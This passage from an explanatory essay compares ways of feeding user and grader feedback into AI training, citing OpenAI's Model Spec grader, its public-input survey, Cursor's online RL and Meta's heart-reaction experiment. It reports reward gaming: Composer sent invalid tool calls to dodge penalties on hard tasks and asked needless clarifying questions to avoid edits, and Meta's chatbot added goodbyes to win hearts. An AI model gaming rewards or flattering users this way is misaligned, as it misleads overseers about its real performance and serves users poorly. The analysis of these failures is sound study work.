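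The wording of the rules leaves room for such biases. In 2025 OpenAI built a grader to rank answers by the Model Spec alone, but suspected that the grader's earlier training on human preferences still influenced how it read the text. The October 2026 version of the Spec still has gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

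A human rater who finds a gap in the rules can ask a question or press a button to report unclear instructions, whereas an AI grader will normally choose a reading without reporting the problem. A lab could recover some of these warnings by running several different graders and sending their disagreements to the people who write the rules. Models with similar training will probably share some misreadings, so an expert should also check a random sample of the cases where the graders agree.

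More seriously, the rules contain no new information from users. If they required the model to refer every question about medicines to a doctor, the grader would mark down every direct answer about painkillers, and the model would score very well on compliance while the woman kept getting refusals. OpenAI lists public feedback and problems found in testing among the main reasons for updating its Spec. A lab that removes its raters therefore depends even more on the people who read complaints and rewrite the rules.

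### Asking the public about the rules

Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should help write future ones. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve such a group. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, explained the rankings and wrote scoring criteria.

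OpenAI compared participants' rankings with those of its Model Spec grader, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much people liked the Spec itself, because some of the disagreement could come from the grader misreading the rules and some from participants disagreeing with one another.

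The researchers tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that made the grader agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. But a person can't read the responses of a much larger panel. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

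OpenAI adopted some changes, including new wording on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the project. Another summary, by the website LLMBase, lists two public preferences that OpenAI didn't adopt, on tailored political content and erotica. The internal reviewers had considered risks that the survey couldn't measure, such as political persuasion aimed at many people at once. Someone judging a single persuasive message may see no harm in it, even if millions of such messages would be dangerous.

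The slow internal review thus provided a check that the participants couldn't. Reviewers also considered product changes already under way, and outsiders can't tell how much those mattered. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion, but OpenAI kept authority over the rules.

### Learning from accepted code

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on its users' behaviour much faster than this. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how an accepted or rejected suggestion becomes a reward. In their simplified example, the model gets 0.75 points if the user accepts, loses 0.25 if the user doesn't, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion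 is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns more by speaking up only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version, records how users respond and trains again. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 instead of 100 and still accept about 30, so they would get about as much useful code with fewer interruptions.

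Optimising a coding assistant only for how often users accept its suggestions is risky. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions, and added other targets, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. A programmer may accept a line and delete it a minute later, so measuring what stays is more informative, though it requires a short wait.

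In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs automated tests before release. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both gains are modest, and the company doesn't give margins of error.

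Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. To read a file or run a command, it has to send an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid instructions, so the model learned to send them on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earned 1 point, failure earned −1 and a hard task had a 20% chance of success. Trying would earn an average of −0.6, while an invalid instruction would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid instructions as failures.

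The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Some of those questions were useful, which made the problem harder to spot. Monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, and staff changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate them for long. That is persuasive for broken code, but less so for mistakes a programmer can't see, such as a security hole in code that works. Fast cycles will also become harder to maintain. Composer now gets users' feedback within an hour, but Cursor expects longer tasks to delay it by several hours. If users respond after ten hours and Cursor still releases a model every five hours, each correction will rely on data from two releases earlier, which is the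 condition that caused overshooting in the delayed-correction model.

### Training on hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions used a less direct measure of success. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The study didn't show that more likeable answers made people stay, or that staying was good for them.

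One round of training took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The lightly trained version's increase in hearts of almost 10% has a 95% range of about 1% to 19%, and the heavily trained version's 28% increase has a range of about 19% to 37%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user can send many.

Meta prevented one common distortion by making sure that its reward model didn't depend much on length, and the chatbot's answers stayed about as long as before. But it didn't prevent the needless goodbyes, perhaps partly because each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the answers that the hearts model was rewarding.

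To fix this, the team tried several weights and favoured a low one. It also suggested a stronger fix for the future, counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then get no credit for the hearts it was likely to attract. Meta hadn't tested this, and it would work only if the helpfulness model gave such goodbyes low scores.

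### When a slow check is worth it

| Option | Delay | What it removes | Who is heard | Main failure | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader with written rules | No wait for raters; training and tests remain | Vendor and raters | Authors of the rules | Grader's bias; gaps in the rules | Clear policies that change often |
| AI grader with expert criteria | The same, plus time to write criteria | People who judge each answer | A few experts | Mistakes the criteria don't mention | Fields with checkable facts |
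| Training on users' actions | About 2 to 5 hours at Cursor | Rules, vendor and raters | Active users | Exploiting the reward | Code completion and similar tasks |
| Training on users' reactions | 1–2 days of training at Meta, plus collection and tests | Rules, vendor and raters | People who click | Charm and flattery | Minor adjustments of tone, with a low weight |
| Public input into rules | No published figure; includes internal review | Some of the staff's guesses about public opinion | A recruited panel | Unrepresentative panel; misread answers | Lasting disagreements about values |

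A layer that delays feedback may also be the one that checks it, so a lab needs to compare the cost of waiting with the harm that the check prevents. Suppose a share $q$ of updates is harmful and the check catches a share $c$ of those. Without it, a bad update does harm $H$ a day for $t$ days until somebody notices and reverses it. A good update brings a benefit $B$ a day, and the check delays every update by $D$ days. The check is worthwhile if

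$$q\,c\,H\,t > (1-q)\,B\,D$$

In an invented case, 5% of updates are harmful and a 14-day check catches 80% of them. If users would notice a bad update within a day, the check is worthwhile only if the daily harm is more than about 330 times the daily benefit. If they would take 60 days to notice, the harm needs to be only about 5.5 times the benefit. The formula also assumes that withdrawing the update ends the harm, which isn't true if someone has already taken a dangerous dose.

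How quickly people notice a mistake therefore matters as much as how bad it is. Broken code fails soon after someone runs it, and the programmer can usually restore the previous version. But a user who has come to believe something false may never report the mistake.

Small biases also build up faster when updates are frequent. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of an unwanted behaviour by 1.1. The first update raises its frequency from 1% to 1.1%, which almost any test would miss. With an update every five hours, the frequency would be about 19% after a week. A lab that updates this often should compare each new model with a fixed version from several weeks earlier as well as with the previous one.

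Feedback can reasonably go straight into training when it is frequent, when later events show whether it was right, and when mistakes are easy to undo. In most projects, a programmer's decision to keep or delete a suggested line of code meets all three conditions. Even then, Cursor's automated tests before release are worth keeping, since they take up little of the five hours. Code that handles passwords or payments needs separate security tests, because users may keep a dangerous line for years.

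User approval shouldn't go straight into training. Users' ratings may have contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update, and a model can learn to please users it harms. Learning directly from ratings is also a poor way to train persuasion, since someone a chatbot has talked into a mistaken view will probably rate the conversation well. Safety reports need human review because users may give a thumbs-down to both justified and needless refusals, and because a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

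The lab can still put the woman's conversation about her painkiller at the top of a pharmacist's reading list the same day she clicks, without letting the click change the model. Once the pharmacist and the safety staff agree on a clearer rule, an AI grader can apply it to thousands of old answers overnight. The pharmacist then checks a sample of the new labels, including those for answers to people who seem to be planning an overdose, before the lab trains the model on them.
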